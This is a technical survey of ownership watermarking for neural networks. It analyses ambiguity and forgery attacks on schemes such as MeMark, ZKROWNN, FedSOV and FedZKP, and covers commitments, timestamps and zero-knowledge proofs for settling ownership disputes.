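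Each unit in a spiking network has an internal level that rises with incoming pulses and slowly drains away. When the level reaches a threshold, the unit fires and the level resets. A MeMark key consists of a secret input, a list of positions (each giving a layer, a unit and a time step) and one bit per position. The owner trains the network so that the secret input pushes the level above the threshold where the bit is 1 and keeps it below where the bit is 0. A judge who can only query the model can use an optional second watermark, reading each bit from which of two possible outputs gets the higher score.

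A dishonest claimant can run any input through a finished network, see which units fire, and write down positions and bits that match them. Riaño and colleagues tried this on an unwatermarked network without changing its weights. Under their rule for this test, a claim passes if at least 22 of 32 bits match in both watermarks.

| What the claimant fits to the network | Internal bits matched | Output bits matched | Verdict |
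|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest random key) | 13 | 20 | Rejected |
| Secret input | 18 | 20 | Rejected |
| Positions and bits | 32 | 16 | Rejected |
| Positions, bits and secret input | 32 | 17 | Rejected |
| All of these and the output pairs | 32 | 32 | Accepted |

Once the claimant could pick pairs that the network already ranked in the right order, the output match rose from 16 bits, the number expected from guessing, to all 32. The honest key's 20 matching output bits were also due to chance.

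A judge can't identify the owner by picking the stronger match, either. Riaño and colleagues also calculated a score from how far each level is from its threshold, and the fitted keys scored a perfect 1.000, higher than any genuine key.

### From key to courtroom

To exclude fitted keys, the owner follows these steps:

1. Draw the key at random.
2. Embed the watermark and hash the finished model.
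3. Compute a commitment to the key and the model's hash.
4. Get an independent timestamp for the commitment.
5. Release the model.
6. In a dispute, open the commitment and let the judge check the key on the suspect's model.

A commitment cannot show that the claimant drew the key at random, and a badly chosen key can match models the claimant never marked. With inputs other than the secret one, only 4.8% of the levels read in MeMark's small test network were above the threshold for a 1. A claimant who registers a key of all 0s could therefore expect about 95% of the internal bits to match on a similar network, even one that somebody else trains later. The rule for MeMark's largest model requires only 51 of 64 bits to match, or 80%. Riaño and colleagues do not test this attack, but a judge could block it by requiring equal numbers of 0s and 1s in the key.

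**The commitment.** MeMark's commitment is a single hash,

c = H(tag, key, owner, release, H(model)),

where H is SHA-256 and the tag is a fixed label. Nobody can work back from c to the key as long as the key is too unpredictable to guess. If it were a four-digit number, anyone could hash all 10,000 possibilities and compare. Riaño and colleagues require at least 128 bits of randomness. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* adds a long random number to the commitment, which would also hide guessable evidence such as a company logo.

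The commitment includes the owner's name so that a thief can't claim a copy of the published commitment as their own. The release identifier ties the key to one version of the model. The owner also records the length of each entry, because otherwise release 2 from "Lab1" and release 12 from "Lab" would both become "Lab12" when the entries are joined.

The model's hash fixes which copy the owner may use as a reference. It will rarely match the suspect's copy, since changing a single weight changes the whole hash. The judge needs the reference copy if the thief has rearranged the network. When Riaño and colleagues shuffled the channels of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters, the average number of matching bits fell from 59.4 of 64 to 32.6, about the level of chance. Pairing the channels with those of the protected copy brought it back to 59.4. *DAWN* (2019), which watermarks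 models through occasional wrong answers, also registers a hash of the model with each watermark. In a dispute, the owner confidentially gives the judge the model to check against the hash.

The timestamp has to come from someone other than the claimant. A timestamp authority can sign the hash together with the time, under the RFC 3161 standard. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) uses this method for chip layouts. The owner sends the authority only a hash, so it never sees the key or the design. Alternatively, the OpenTimestamps service can anchor the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, dates its records with both methods because they fail in different ways. A dishonest authority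 could sign a false date. The ledger is very hard to backdate, but the proof is available only after the hash has entered a block.

The owner should have the evidence timestamped before giving the model to anyone, including contractors and trial customers. Anyone who gets a copy earlier can fit a key to the model and register that key first.

When the commitment is opened, the judge recomputes the hash, checks that the timestamp is earlier than the suspect model's release, and reads the watermark. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* also has the auditor record a hash of the suspect model so that nobody can later swap in another version.

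Opening the commitment reveals the key, which helps thieves erase the watermark from other copies. Revealing only part of it limits the damage. When Riaño and colleagues gave an attacker up to 75% of the positions and bits, the attacker reversed every known bit but left all the others intact. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) allows the owner to commit to each trigger input and its label separately, so the owner could open some and keep the rest secret. But the judge would have to choose which ones to open. Otherwise, a claimant could commit to a thousand random inputs for a ten-class model and open only the hundred or so whose labels happened to match the model's predictions.

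### Three disputes

Suppose Alice trains a model and Bob steals it. The table shows who wins if the judge favors the earliest registration whose evidence still matches.

| Dispute | Alice | Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted key | Registers on 1 March, releases on 1 April | Fits a key and registers it on 1 June | Alice |
| Overwriting | Registers on 1 March, releases on 1 April | Embeds a second watermark and registers it on 1 June | Alice, if her watermark is still readable |
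| Unregistered owner | Never registers | Steals the model before release and registers on 1 March | Bob |

Bob's claim should fail if the timestamp shows that he registered his key after Alice released the model, because he could already have fitted the key to it by then. This holds even if Alice never registered, provided she can prove when she released the model.

Resolving an overwriting dispute requires comparing dates, because both watermarks can be genuine. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which a server and many clients train a model together without pooling their data. The server gives each client a copy that responds to a different trigger word, so that it can trace a leak. In one test, a client added its own watermark to its copy. The original trigger still worked 98.43% of the time, and the new one worked 99.67% of the time. Riaño and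 colleagues likewise found that adding a second key to a MeMark model left the first key unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues propose using two timestamps to settle such cases. One goes into the signed message that determines the trigger word, and a certification authority records the other when it registers the trigger. If a model responds to several triggers, the earliest registration wins. They do not test the proposal. The signer can write any date in the message, so the protection comes from the authority's record. *DAWN* proposed a similar rule in 2019, treating the model with the first published commitment as the original.

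A later watermark can be legitimate rather than a sign of theft. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) consider open language models that several developers adapt in turn, each adding a watermark. Their method verifies each contribution separately and does not try to recover the order in which they were made. The earliest registration may then identify who made the base model, while a later claimant may still own an adaptation.

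If Bob erases Alice's watermark before adding his own, the judge has no readable evidence from her to compare. She can still produce the copy whose hash she registered and show that Bob's weights derive from it. This won't work if Bob trained a new model on the stolen model's answers. When Riaño and colleagues trained a model this way, it performed almost as well as the original, but 53% of its internal watermark bits were wrong.

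The timestamp gives the wrong result when Alice never registered. It proves that Bob had his evidence on 1 March, not that he trained the model. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* has the auditor return "inconclusive" when a valid prior commitment is missing, which is better for Alice than losing. To win, she needs other dated evidence, such as training records. A false accuser who registers before an innocent developer's model exists has the same advantage as Bob.

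### Asking for a model without the rival's watermark

An older rule tries to settle disputes without dates. Judges in image disputes could ask both parties for their unmarked originals. If Alice's watermark appears in Bob's "original" and his does not appear in hers, Bob must have made his image from hers. Lee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models by asking both parties for one that has no watermark and is about as accurate as the disputed model.

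Bob could try to meet this demand by removing Alice's watermark. Lee and colleagues reply that if he could, he would have deployed the clean version from the start and there would be no dispute. But Bob may learn her trigger inputs only when she reveals them to the judge, and he can then use them to remove the watermark. He may also want to be recognized as the owner, for instance to sell licences.

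Lee and colleagues' own experiments show that removal is often possible. They trained new models on the answers of 55 watermarked ones, then embedded the thief's trigger set in the new models. In 24 cases, the thief's triggers clearly outperformed the owner's, and in 21 of these the gap was at least 60 percentage points. When the thief instead fitted triggers to the new models without changing them, the gap was at least 20 points in 23 cases. These counts exclude models that lost more than 5 points of accuracy. Bob could save a copy of the new model before adding his watermark and present it as his unmarked original. Alice could present hers too, so the judge still could not decide between them.

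The rule can also fail Alice when Bob fits a key. In the three-weight layer from the start, w = (0.5, −1, 0.25), the weights might have been (0.8, −0.7, 0.2) before Alice embedded her watermark. With her key, these earlier weights give 111 instead of her watermark, 101, so her original is clean. But Bob's key rows, (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2), give sums of −0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, which read as 011, the watermark he claims. He fitted his key to the marked weights, but it also matches her original because embedding changed the weights so little.

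*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* relies on a version of this rule. Its watermark is in the embedding layer, the table that turns words into lists of numbers. The paper argues that only the real owner can supply both an unmarked original and a model with a single watermark. It considers a thief who adds a second watermark and one who works backwards to a counterfeit original. The owner's watermark survives in both cases, but the paper does not cover a thief who removes it first.

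The paper's experiments use Llama3, Phi3 and Gemma, whose unmarked weights anyone can download. An owner who watermarked one of these models could not prove ownership by producing the original, since the thief could produce it too. If the owner had left the embedding layer unchanged apart from the watermark, the thief could also erase the watermark by replacing that layer with the public version.

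### What a trusted party can guarantee

Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003), in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*, prove how much a trusted party can help in image watermarking. They counter the trial-and-error attack on hashed watermarks by preventing the forger from generating valid candidates.

A watermark is valid only if it contains a digital signature from the trusted party, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret signing key can create. In the version they recommend, the watermark is

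W = (ID, Sign(O, ID, K)),

where ID identifies the owner, O is the unmarked original and K is the watermarking key. The judge accepts the claim only if W is detectable in the disputed picture and the digital signature is valid.

Suppose a forger has a program that finds an acceptable watermark for a given picture with probability ε, without contacting the trusted party. Anyone could run this program on a random picture, and whenever it succeeded, its output would contain a valid digital signature that the trusted party had never issued. This procedure would therefore forge signatures with probability ε and take barely longer than the program itself. If forging signatures is infeasible, ε must be negligible. This holds whatever the detector's false-positive rate, because even a detector that found every watermark in every picture would not supply the missing signature.

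Adelsbach and colleagues use a similar argument to show that nobody can copy Alice's watermark onto another picture, because the digital signature covers her original. They recommend signing O, ID and K with a single signature, because an attacker could take separate signatures from two valid watermarks and combine them into a third.

But Bob can use the trusted party too. He can invent an original, submit it with his name and a key, and test whether the resulting watermark is detectable in Alice's picture. If the false-positive rate is high enough, trial and error works again. Adelsbach and colleagues leave open whether any scheme can withstand unlimited requests regardless of its detector. They suggest that, in practice, the trusted party could keep a database of submissions and refuse to sign anything that looks like an earlier one.

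The proof also applies to neural networks because nothing in it is specific to images. It rules out fitted keys from anyone without access to the trusted party, as long as the digital signature covers everything the claimant could otherwise adjust, including MeMark's secret input and positions.

For a thief who does have access, the number of requests depends on the length of the watermark and the threshold. If the bits of an unrelated watermark behave like coin tosses, the chance of a match is:

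| Bits required | Chance per request |
|---|---|
| 22 of 32 (one of MeMark's two watermarks) | 1 in 40 |
| 51 of 64 (MeMark on SpikeGPT) | about 1 in a million |
| 227 of 256 (NeuralMark) | less than 10⁻³⁷ |

With a long enough watermark, Bob has practically no chance of guessing a valid one, even with unlimited requests. But he can still get one valid watermark from the trusted party and train the stolen model to carry it. The proof defines an ambiguity attack as one that leaves the disputed object unchanged, so it doesn't cover this attack.

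A database could stop a thief from registering a stolen model if the trusted party recognized it. For networks, the trusted party would compare weights or fingerprints rather than look for similar pictures. But a registry that rejected every similar model would also turn away honest developers who had adapted an open one. It could instead accept such a model and record which earlier entry it resembles.

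### Who would run a registry

A timestamp authority needs to be honest only about the time, and it receives only hashes. A certification authority like the one Zhao and colleagues propose would also hold the triggers, so a break-in could expose the evidence for many models. A trusted party that compared models would also need their weights or fingerprints, which developers may be reluctant to hand over, especially if a competitor ran the registry.

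*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), which covers watermarks in AI-generated content, proposes a public registry of certified systems that also lists revoked certificates. It treats the choice and oversight of auditors as a central question. A registry for model ownership would need revocation too. If a court found that Bob had registered a stolen model, the registry should mark his entry so that he couldn't use its early date against someone else.

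Neither Riaño and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues describe a real dispute that registered evidence has settled, or an operating registry for model watermarks. An owner can still get a dated commitment from a general timestamp service without waiting for a dedicated registry.

These services do little to stop a claimant from registering many keys and later revealing only the one that matches, a risk Riaño and colleagues acknowledge. They tested 30,000 random keys on SpikeGPT and none passed, which puts the false-positive rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.01%, a claimant with 10,000 keys would have a 63% chance that at least one matched. That chance drops to about 1% if the bits behave like coin tosses.

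Charging for each timestamp would not help much, because a claimant can put 10,000 keys in one file and register a single hash of it. The judge should therefore require the claimant to reveal the whole file and should raise the threshold to account for the number of keys in it. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* has claimants commit in advance to a rule for combining several keys. A claimant could still register a separate hash for each key, and an authority that sees only hashes wouldn't know they came from the same person. A registry that verified identities could count each claimant's registrations, but it could not just allow one key per owner, because an honest owner may need several. Under *DAWN*, an owner registers a separate watermark for every customer, may update each one as the customer sends more queries, and needs only one to match.

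## Proving ownership without revealing the secret

An owner who reveals a passport, key or trigger set in a dispute helps thieves reuse it, base forgeries on it or erase the watermark from other copies. Xiong and colleagues point out that the owner of a language model must show at least one prompt and its response, even to the thief. But if the key stays private, outsiders can't tell whether the detector ran faithfully, as Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025) note in *PVMark*, their study of watermarks in generated text.

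### Proving knowledge of a secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover always succeeds, and a prover whose statement is false has practically no chance.

Suppose Alice has published y = gᵏ in a system where nobody can feasibly recover k from y, as with a chameleon hash. She can prove that she knows k in three steps:

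1. She picks a random number a and sends t = gᵃ.
2. The judge picks a random number c and sends it to her.
3. She replies with z = a + ck, and the judge checks that gᶻ = t × yᶜ.

If k = 3, a = 5 and c = 2, then z = 11, and g¹¹ = g⁵ × (g³)². The judge doesn't learn k, because a masks it and Alice never uses the same a twice. Someone who doesn't know k could prepare an answer for one value of c, but can't predict which value the judge will send.

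Alice can turn these steps into a digital signature by computing c herself as the hash of t and a message. Her private key is k, and anyone can check the signature with her public key, y.

### An early version for images

Zero-knowledge detection can make an ambiguity attack harder to spot, because the judge no longer sees the claimant's watermark. *Zero-knowledge watermark detection resistant to ambiguity attacks* (Li and Chang, 2006) addresses both the need for secrecy and the threat of ambiguity attacks. In Li and Chang's 2004 scheme, only sequences from a pseudo-random generator are valid watermarks. A zero-knowledge version has to prove that the hidden watermark is in the image and that it is valid.

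The 2004 scheme was far from practical. *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking* (2006) calculates that the scheme needs a watermark of more than 3.07 billion numbers, many times the number of pixels in an ordinary picture. *Security Models of Digital Watermarking* (2007) describes a public contest in which attackers who could query a detector as often as they liked removed watermarks without knowing how the method worked. An owner who offered a proof for any file on request would give attackers such a detector, even if no single proof revealed anything about the key.

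### What ZKROWNN proves

Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to the activation watermark DeepSigns. The owner's secret consists of trigger inputs, a matrix A, the watermark bits and the choice of layer. The suspect's model and the permitted error rate are public. The proof covers this calculation:

1. Run the trigger inputs through the model as far as the watermarked layer.
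2. Average the activations there.
3. Multiply the averages by A and turn each result into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative.
4. Compare these bits with the watermark and output 1 if few enough are wrong.

The choice of layer is hard to keep secret because the verifier has to know which calculation the proof covers, and that calculation stops at the chosen layer.

Before the first proof, a trusted party generates one key for proving and another for checking. Each new network architecture needs new keys, and anyone who kept the random numbers used to make them could forge proofs. Once the keys exist, the prover generates a proof once, and anyone can check it without contacting the prover.

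Sheybani and colleagues tested two small networks with a 32-bit watermark in the first hidden layer.

| | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the keys | 68 s | 32 s |
| Proving | 45 s | 11 s |
| Checking | 29.4 ms | 1 ms |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Size of the proving key | 280 MB | 117 MB |
| Size of the checking key | 16 MB | 35 KB |

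The key used to check the proof grows with the number of public weights it covers. The first layer has 401,408 of these weights in the fully connected network and 864 in the convolutional one. The proof hides the owner's secret but not the model, so an owner who wants the public to check the proof must also publish the weights of the stolen copy.

The fully connected network needed too much memory even for a computer with 128 GB. Sheybani and colleagues therefore calculated a small part of the first layer beforehand and entered the results as private inputs. The proof doesn't cover that part, so a dishonest prover could enter different numbers.

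### A proof that any claimant can produce

Sheybani and colleagues assume that the prover follows the protocol. The cryptography already stops a prover from faking the arithmetic, except in the part calculated beforehand, so the assumption matters more for where the key came from.

The watermark is a private input to the proof, so a thief can make one up. The thief feeds random pictures to the stolen model, multiplies the average activations by a random matrix, and declares the resulting 32 bits to be the watermark. All the bits match, and the proof is valid. The thief could do the same with an innocent developer's model. Publishing the watermark would not prevent this, because the thief could choose a matrix that produces it.

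A valid ZKROWNN proof shows that the prover knows a key that extracts a watermark from the model, but not when the prover made the key. Unlike Li and Chang's scheme, ZKROWNN doesn't check whether the hidden watermark is valid.

The owner could supply the missing test by registering a commitment to the key and watermark before releasing the model. The commitment would become a public input, and the proof would also have to show that the hidden key and watermark open it. Because the judge can't inspect the key, the proof would have to cover any other rule about keys too, such as requiring equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

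The proof should also name the claimant, as the commitment does. Otherwise, Bob could submit Alice's 127-byte file as his own.

### A watermark that only the owner can sign for

*FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) makes the watermark public and requires claimants to prove that they hold a private key. The scheme is for federated learning, in which clients jointly train and own a model.

1. Each client generates a private key and a matching public key.
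2. The server joins all the public keys and hashes them into a short digest.
3. The clients train the model to carry the digest. To read it, one multiplies the scale factors of certain normalization layers by a public random matrix and takes the signs of the results.
4. In a dispute, the verifier reads these bits from the suspect's model and compares them with the hash of the public keys.
5. The verifier sends the claimant a random message. The claimant signs it, and the verifier checks the digital signature with a public key from the list.

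Someone who records the whole dispute gets a digital signature for one message, but the next verifier will use a different message. Yang and colleagues prove that anyone who could forge a new signature could also solve the q-strong Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Signing takes about 11 milliseconds, and checking a signature takes about 40.

The message that Alice signs should name the judge and the disputed model. If it is only a random number, Bob can impersonate Alice. He tells a judge that he is Alice, sends her the judge's number in a separate dispute that he runs himself, and gives her digital signature to the judge. Yang and colleagues rule out this attack by assuming that verifiers follow the protocol.

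**Tolerating errors.** Training and removal attacks damage some bits, so the verifier has to accept an imperfect match. Suppose the digest has n bits and the verifier allows E errors. A thief could change E of the model's bits to match the hash of their own public key, then rely on the tolerance for another E. The thief's hash only has to be within 2E bits of the owner's, which happens for a random key with probability

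2⁻ⁿ Σ C(n, i), summed from i = 0 to 2E,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Yang and colleagues set E so that this probability is about 2⁻¹²⁸.

| Length of the digest | Errors allowed | Lowest acceptable match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 153 | 85.05% |
| 2,048 bits | 365 | 82.17% |

The FedSOV experiments used AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DistilBERT, a small language model. Accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with ordinary federated training, and more than 99% of the digest matched however many clients took part. With an earlier scheme, FedIPR, in which every client embeds its own 100 bits, the match fell towards 50% as the number of clients grew. In ResNet-18, FedSOV's digest remained almost undamaged after 50 epochs of further training and after pruning.

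A thief who generates a new key pair can sign honestly, so the theorem about forged digital signatures doesn't apply. The thief only needs the model to carry the hash of the new public key. The error calculation assumes that the thief can't change more than E bits without ruining the model. To support this, Yang and colleagues added random noise to the scale factors, and ResNet-18 lost at least 14 percentage points of accuracy before the match dropped below the limit. But a thief can choose the changes instead of making them at random.

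Suppose two channels have scale factors 0.5 and 1, and the public matrix multiplies them by 2 and −3 and adds the results to get one bit. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the bit is 0. The thief multiplies the first channel's scale and bias by 4 and divides the weights that receive this channel by 4. The network's outputs stay the same, but the sum becomes 4 − 3 = 1, so the bit changes to 1.

The layers of ResNet-18 that carry the digest allow about 1,536 independent rescalings of this kind, more than the 1,024 bits of the shorter digest, so a thief should normally be able to write a completely new one without losing accuracy. Yang and colleagues don't test this. Overwriting would probably make the owner's digest unreadable, and the owner would need a registered copy of the original model to restore it.

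### A puzzle instead of a key pair

In the same team's *FedZKP* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), each client publishes a puzzle and keeps the solution secret. The watermark is the hash of all the puzzles, and the clients embed it in the same way, so the rescaling attack also applies.

The puzzle is a list of equations in bits, some of them deliberately wrong:

y = A·s ⊕ e,

where A is a public table of bits, s is the secret solution and ⊕ is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. The error list e has a 1 for each wrong equation. For example, let the five left-hand sides be s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂ and s₁ ⊕ s₂. The solution s = (1, 0) gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The client flips the third value, publishes 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 and announces that exactly one equation is wrong. Only (1, 0) fits. One can find it here by trying all four possibilities, but with hundreds of unknowns and enough equations, nobody knows a feasible method.

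To prove knowledge of s, the claimant commits to three scrambled values in each round, and the verifier picks two of them to open. Each choice lets the verifier check either that the values fit the equations or that the number of errors is right, but never reveals enough to work out s. An impostor can prepare for two of the three choices, and so passes a round with probability 2/3. The chance of passing all 300 rounds is about 10⁻⁵³. For a puzzle with 600 equations and 500 unknowns, Yang and colleagues report that 300 rounds took 2.2 seconds to prove and 17.9 seconds to check.

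However, an impostor can easily solve a puzzle of that size. A quarter of its equations, or 150, are wrong. The impostor picks 500 independent equations, declares 100 of them wrong and solves for the 500 unknowns in the usual way. Each of the remaining 100 equations then has an even chance of being wrong. The total number of wrong equations is exactly 150 in about 8% of attempts, so the impostor should succeed after about a dozen. The result won't be the client's solution, but the proof accepts any solution that fits.

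Yang and colleagues cite a recommendation of 512 unknowns for a modest level of security. With that many unknowns, a puzzle needs at least about 2,700 equations to make unintended solutions rare, and the larger table would make the proof slower. Their security theorem adds the chance of finding a public puzzle with a close enough hash to the chance of guessing correctly in every round, but it leaves out the chance of solving the puzzle, so it doesn't reveal the weakness.

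Embedding the hash lowered accuracy by no more than 2%. AlexNet could carry 1,408 bits without error and ResNet-18 could carry 3,712. Longer watermarks had errors, but the match stayed above the security limit up to 1,664 bits for AlexNet and 4,500 for ResNet-18.

### Proofs for larger models

The computation needed for a digital signature doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the computation needed to prove a calculation does. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, still present ZKROWNN as their method for proving ownership, and two of them helped to develop it. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) avoids the problem for watermarks in generated code by proving only the calculation done by a small network that extracts the watermark.

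Other kinds of proof have been used on much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an existing system that proves a language model's output came from a particular set of weights. For Llama-2-7B, proving took 388.3 seconds and checking took 2.36 seconds. The paper's own protocol takes only 12.44 milliseconds to check a proof, but it reveals some of the model's weights and activations.

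*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of how a model was trained, uses the largest model so far, with 13 billion parameters. Proving took 130.6 seconds for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for this model. None of these large-scale proofs shows that a model carries an ownership watermark.

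Proving ownership without revealing the secret could take much less computation if the watermark is in the weights, because the prover doesn't have to run the model. Reading the 256 bits of Uchida and colleagues' watermark takes 147,456 multiplications. One of ZKROWNN's test calculations contained about two million multiplications and took 19 seconds to prove. A passport would be harder to keep secret this way because, although the signature depends on only a few layers, the fidelity test, the first of *CHIP*'s four tests, runs the whole network on thousands of images.

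### Where a prior commitment is still necessary

| Threat | ZKROWNN | FedSOV and FedZKP |
|---|---|---|
| An observer reuses the evidence | Prevented if the proof names the claimant | Prevented, if FedZKP's puzzle has enough equations |
| An observer learns how to erase the watermark | Prevented | Possible, because the watermark and its location are public |
| A thief fits evidence to the unchanged model | Requires a prior commitment | Prevented by the hash |
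| A thief embeds a second watermark | Requires a prior commitment | Requires a prior commitment |
| A false accuser prepares evidence before the victim's model exists | Requires a commitment and limits on the key | Prevented by the fixed public matrix |

In the last case, a commitment alone would not protect an innocent developer from a ZKROWNN claim. Many networks apply a ReLU in each layer, so their activations are never negative. If the watermark is in such a layer, a column of positive numbers in the key matrix A produces a 1 with practically any network, and a column of negative numbers produces a 0. An accuser could therefore choose the columns to produce any watermark, register it, and later claim someone else's model. The zero-knowledge proof would hide the suspicious matrix from the judge. To prevent this, the rules could require A to come from a public random source, as the matrix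 in FedSOV does. The judge would still need to measure how well the key matches independent models.

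## Testing a defence and reading the results

Registration and zero-knowledge proofs both depend on wrong evidence hardly ever matching a model. An evaluator can find out whether that is true, and whether a forger can get around it, in six steps:

1. State what the attacker has, what they may change and which verdicts count as a win.
2. Fix the thresholds, test data and permitted evidence before running any attack.
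3. Attack at every level, from random guessing to someone who holds the genuine evidence.
4. Let the attackers redesign their methods to suit the defence.
5. Try honest and dishonest evidence on innocent models.
6. Report what each attack cost, compared with training a new model.

### Carrying out the steps

The claim made for a defence can be narrow, as long as it is clear. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, hides messages in models that turn random noise into pictures or sound by following learned velocities. The method recovered every 32-bit message in full across eight combinations of generator and data. But the watermark follows a publicly known wave pattern, and subtracting that pattern from a CIFAR-10 model left only 48% of the bits correct, with almost no change in image quality. Wang therefore limits the claim to audits where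 nobody is trying to cheat.

*HDMark* (2026) makes a stronger claim for classifiers that represent data as very long vectors. It assumes an attacker who has a full copy of the model and can retrain it, prune it, reorder its dimensions or add another watermark. A claimant could also search for a key and identity that happen to match someone else's model, so the owner must commit to both before releasing the model. Testing the watermark without this commitment would not show whether the whole scheme resists forgery.

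Thresholds should be based on the error rate the judge can accept. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026), which covers video-generation models, sets a limit on false positives first and then chooses the number of videos and the number of matches required. Results can change a great deal with the threshold, so a researcher who chose it after the test could pick which result to report. When Lee and colleagues retrained 55 watermarked models, the owner's claim failed for 19 of them if the judge required 10% of the trigger inputs to work, but for 36 if the judge required 80%.

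Random guesses are useful mainly for checking that the verification code works. The evaluator should then try fitting keys to the frozen weights, attacks that use training data and attacks that use the genuine evidence, searching for the best settings for each. The evaluator should also test a separate attacker who erases the owner's watermark and adds a new one.

An adaptive attacker targets the part of the evidence that can still be changed. If the passport is hashed, gradient descent on the hash will fail even when the rest of the scheme is weak. The attacker would do better to retrain the weights to carry a new hash, or to choose a convenient small network if the rules let claimants supply one.

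Innocent models should include some that other people trained on similar data or from the same published recipe. Liu and colleagues describe setting a threshold at the highest score among several independent models. With nine such models, a tenth independent model would have a one-in-ten chance of scoring higher, so this threshold is far too lenient for accusing anyone of theft. The evaluator also needs to act as a false accuser, preparing evidence before the innocent models exist.

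An evaluation should report the computing time and the data an attack needs separately. Forging a key for Uchida's watermark took Fan and colleagues 2.5% of the time needed to train the model. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the overwriting attacker trained for 100 epochs on the complete training set, while the original model took 200, so a thief who had to do this would save at most half the computing time. Lee and colleagues' strongest thief trained a new model from scratch on the stolen model's answers, which saves little computing time but doesn't need the owner's data.

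### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose a claimant presents n bits, and each has an even chance of matching the model. All 2ⁿ patterns of matches and errors are then equally likely. There are C(n, i) patterns with exactly i errors, so the chance of at least k matches is

p = 2⁻ⁿ Σ C(n, i), summed from i = 0 to n − k.

A match rate means little without the length of the watermark. For a 10-bit watermark, 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns match at least nine bits (one with no errors and ten with one error), so a random pattern has about a 1% chance of matching at least 90% of the bits. For a 256-bit watermark, that chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

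Yao and colleagues use this formula to set NeuralMark's threshold. They state that the chance of matching at least 88.28% of 256 bits is below 2⁻¹²⁸. But 226 matching bits (88.28125%) are enough to pass, and the chance of 30 or fewer errors is 1.1 × 10⁻³⁸, or about 2⁻¹²⁶, almost four times the stated limit of 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. Requiring 227 matches, or 88.67%, meets the limit by lowering the chance to about 2⁻¹²⁹. The mistake makes no practical difference here, but stating the threshold as a number of bits avoids such rounding problems.

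### When the bits are not independent

The formula holds for a hashed watermark if the hash behaves like a random string and the model's bits don't depend on the hash. The model's bits don't need to be evenly split between 0s and 1s, because each bit of a random hash has a 50% chance of matching even if the model's bits are all 1s.

Wang proves a similar result for messages of L bits, showing that an unmarked model gives the claimed message with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The proof requires keys that are independent of the model's responses and make every message equally likely. A forger who picks a key after querying the model breaks the first condition. In a test with five-bit messages, about 3.1% of fresh keys matched, which agrees with the predicted 1 in 32.

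NeuralMark's hash is harder to analyze because it also selects the weights. The bits read from the model therefore change with the hash they must match, and a forger may be able to exploit this. For example, a layer might have the weights 1, 0, 0, 1, with a two-bit watermark and a single round of filtering. The judge averages each half of the remaining weights. Under the forger's key, the first bit comes from the first average minus half the second, and the second bit from the second average minus half the first.

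| Hash of the key | Weights kept | Averages | Results with the key | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −0.5 | 10 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 1 | 01 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 11 |

The same key matches for every hash except 00, which keeps no weights. With one round of filtering, a forger could find such a key for a larger layer by solving linear equations, if there are at least as many averages as bits and the averaging groups line up with the repeated hash. NeuralMark uses four rounds by default, and each additional round shifts the positions in a way that depends on the hash. The equations are then no longer linear, so such a key would be much harder to find. But Yao and colleagues' proof does not rule out such a key, because it assumes an even chance for every bit.

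Bits can also depend on one another. If a 64-bit watermark consisted of 32 bits, each read twice, the chance of at least 51 matches would rise from about one in a million to one in 3,700. An evaluator can check for dependence by testing many random keys. If the 64 bits are independent, the number of matches should average 32 with a standard deviation of 4. With the repeated bits, the standard deviation would be 5.7.

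Repeated measurements raise the same problem. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* adds up matching bits over many videos, so even a match rate of 55% can become convincing. If all the bits were independent, the probability of at least 1,100 matches out of 2,000 by chance would be about four in a million. But if the detector tends to output the same bits for every video from an innocent model, a chance match will recur across videos, and adding more videos won't strengthen the evidence.

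### What a search costs

A forger who can make one attempt after another needs about 1/p of them on average. Consider a passport scheme with a 64-bit hash in which the judge allows three errors. The number of acceptable strings is

1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,745.

Since there are 2⁶⁴ possible strings, about one attempt in 4.2 × 10¹⁴, or 2⁴⁸·⁶, succeeds. The forger first finds a passport that keeps the model accurate, then repeatedly changes it by amounts too small to affect any sign and hashes each version. The bits read from the model stay the same, so each attempt takes little more computation than one hash.

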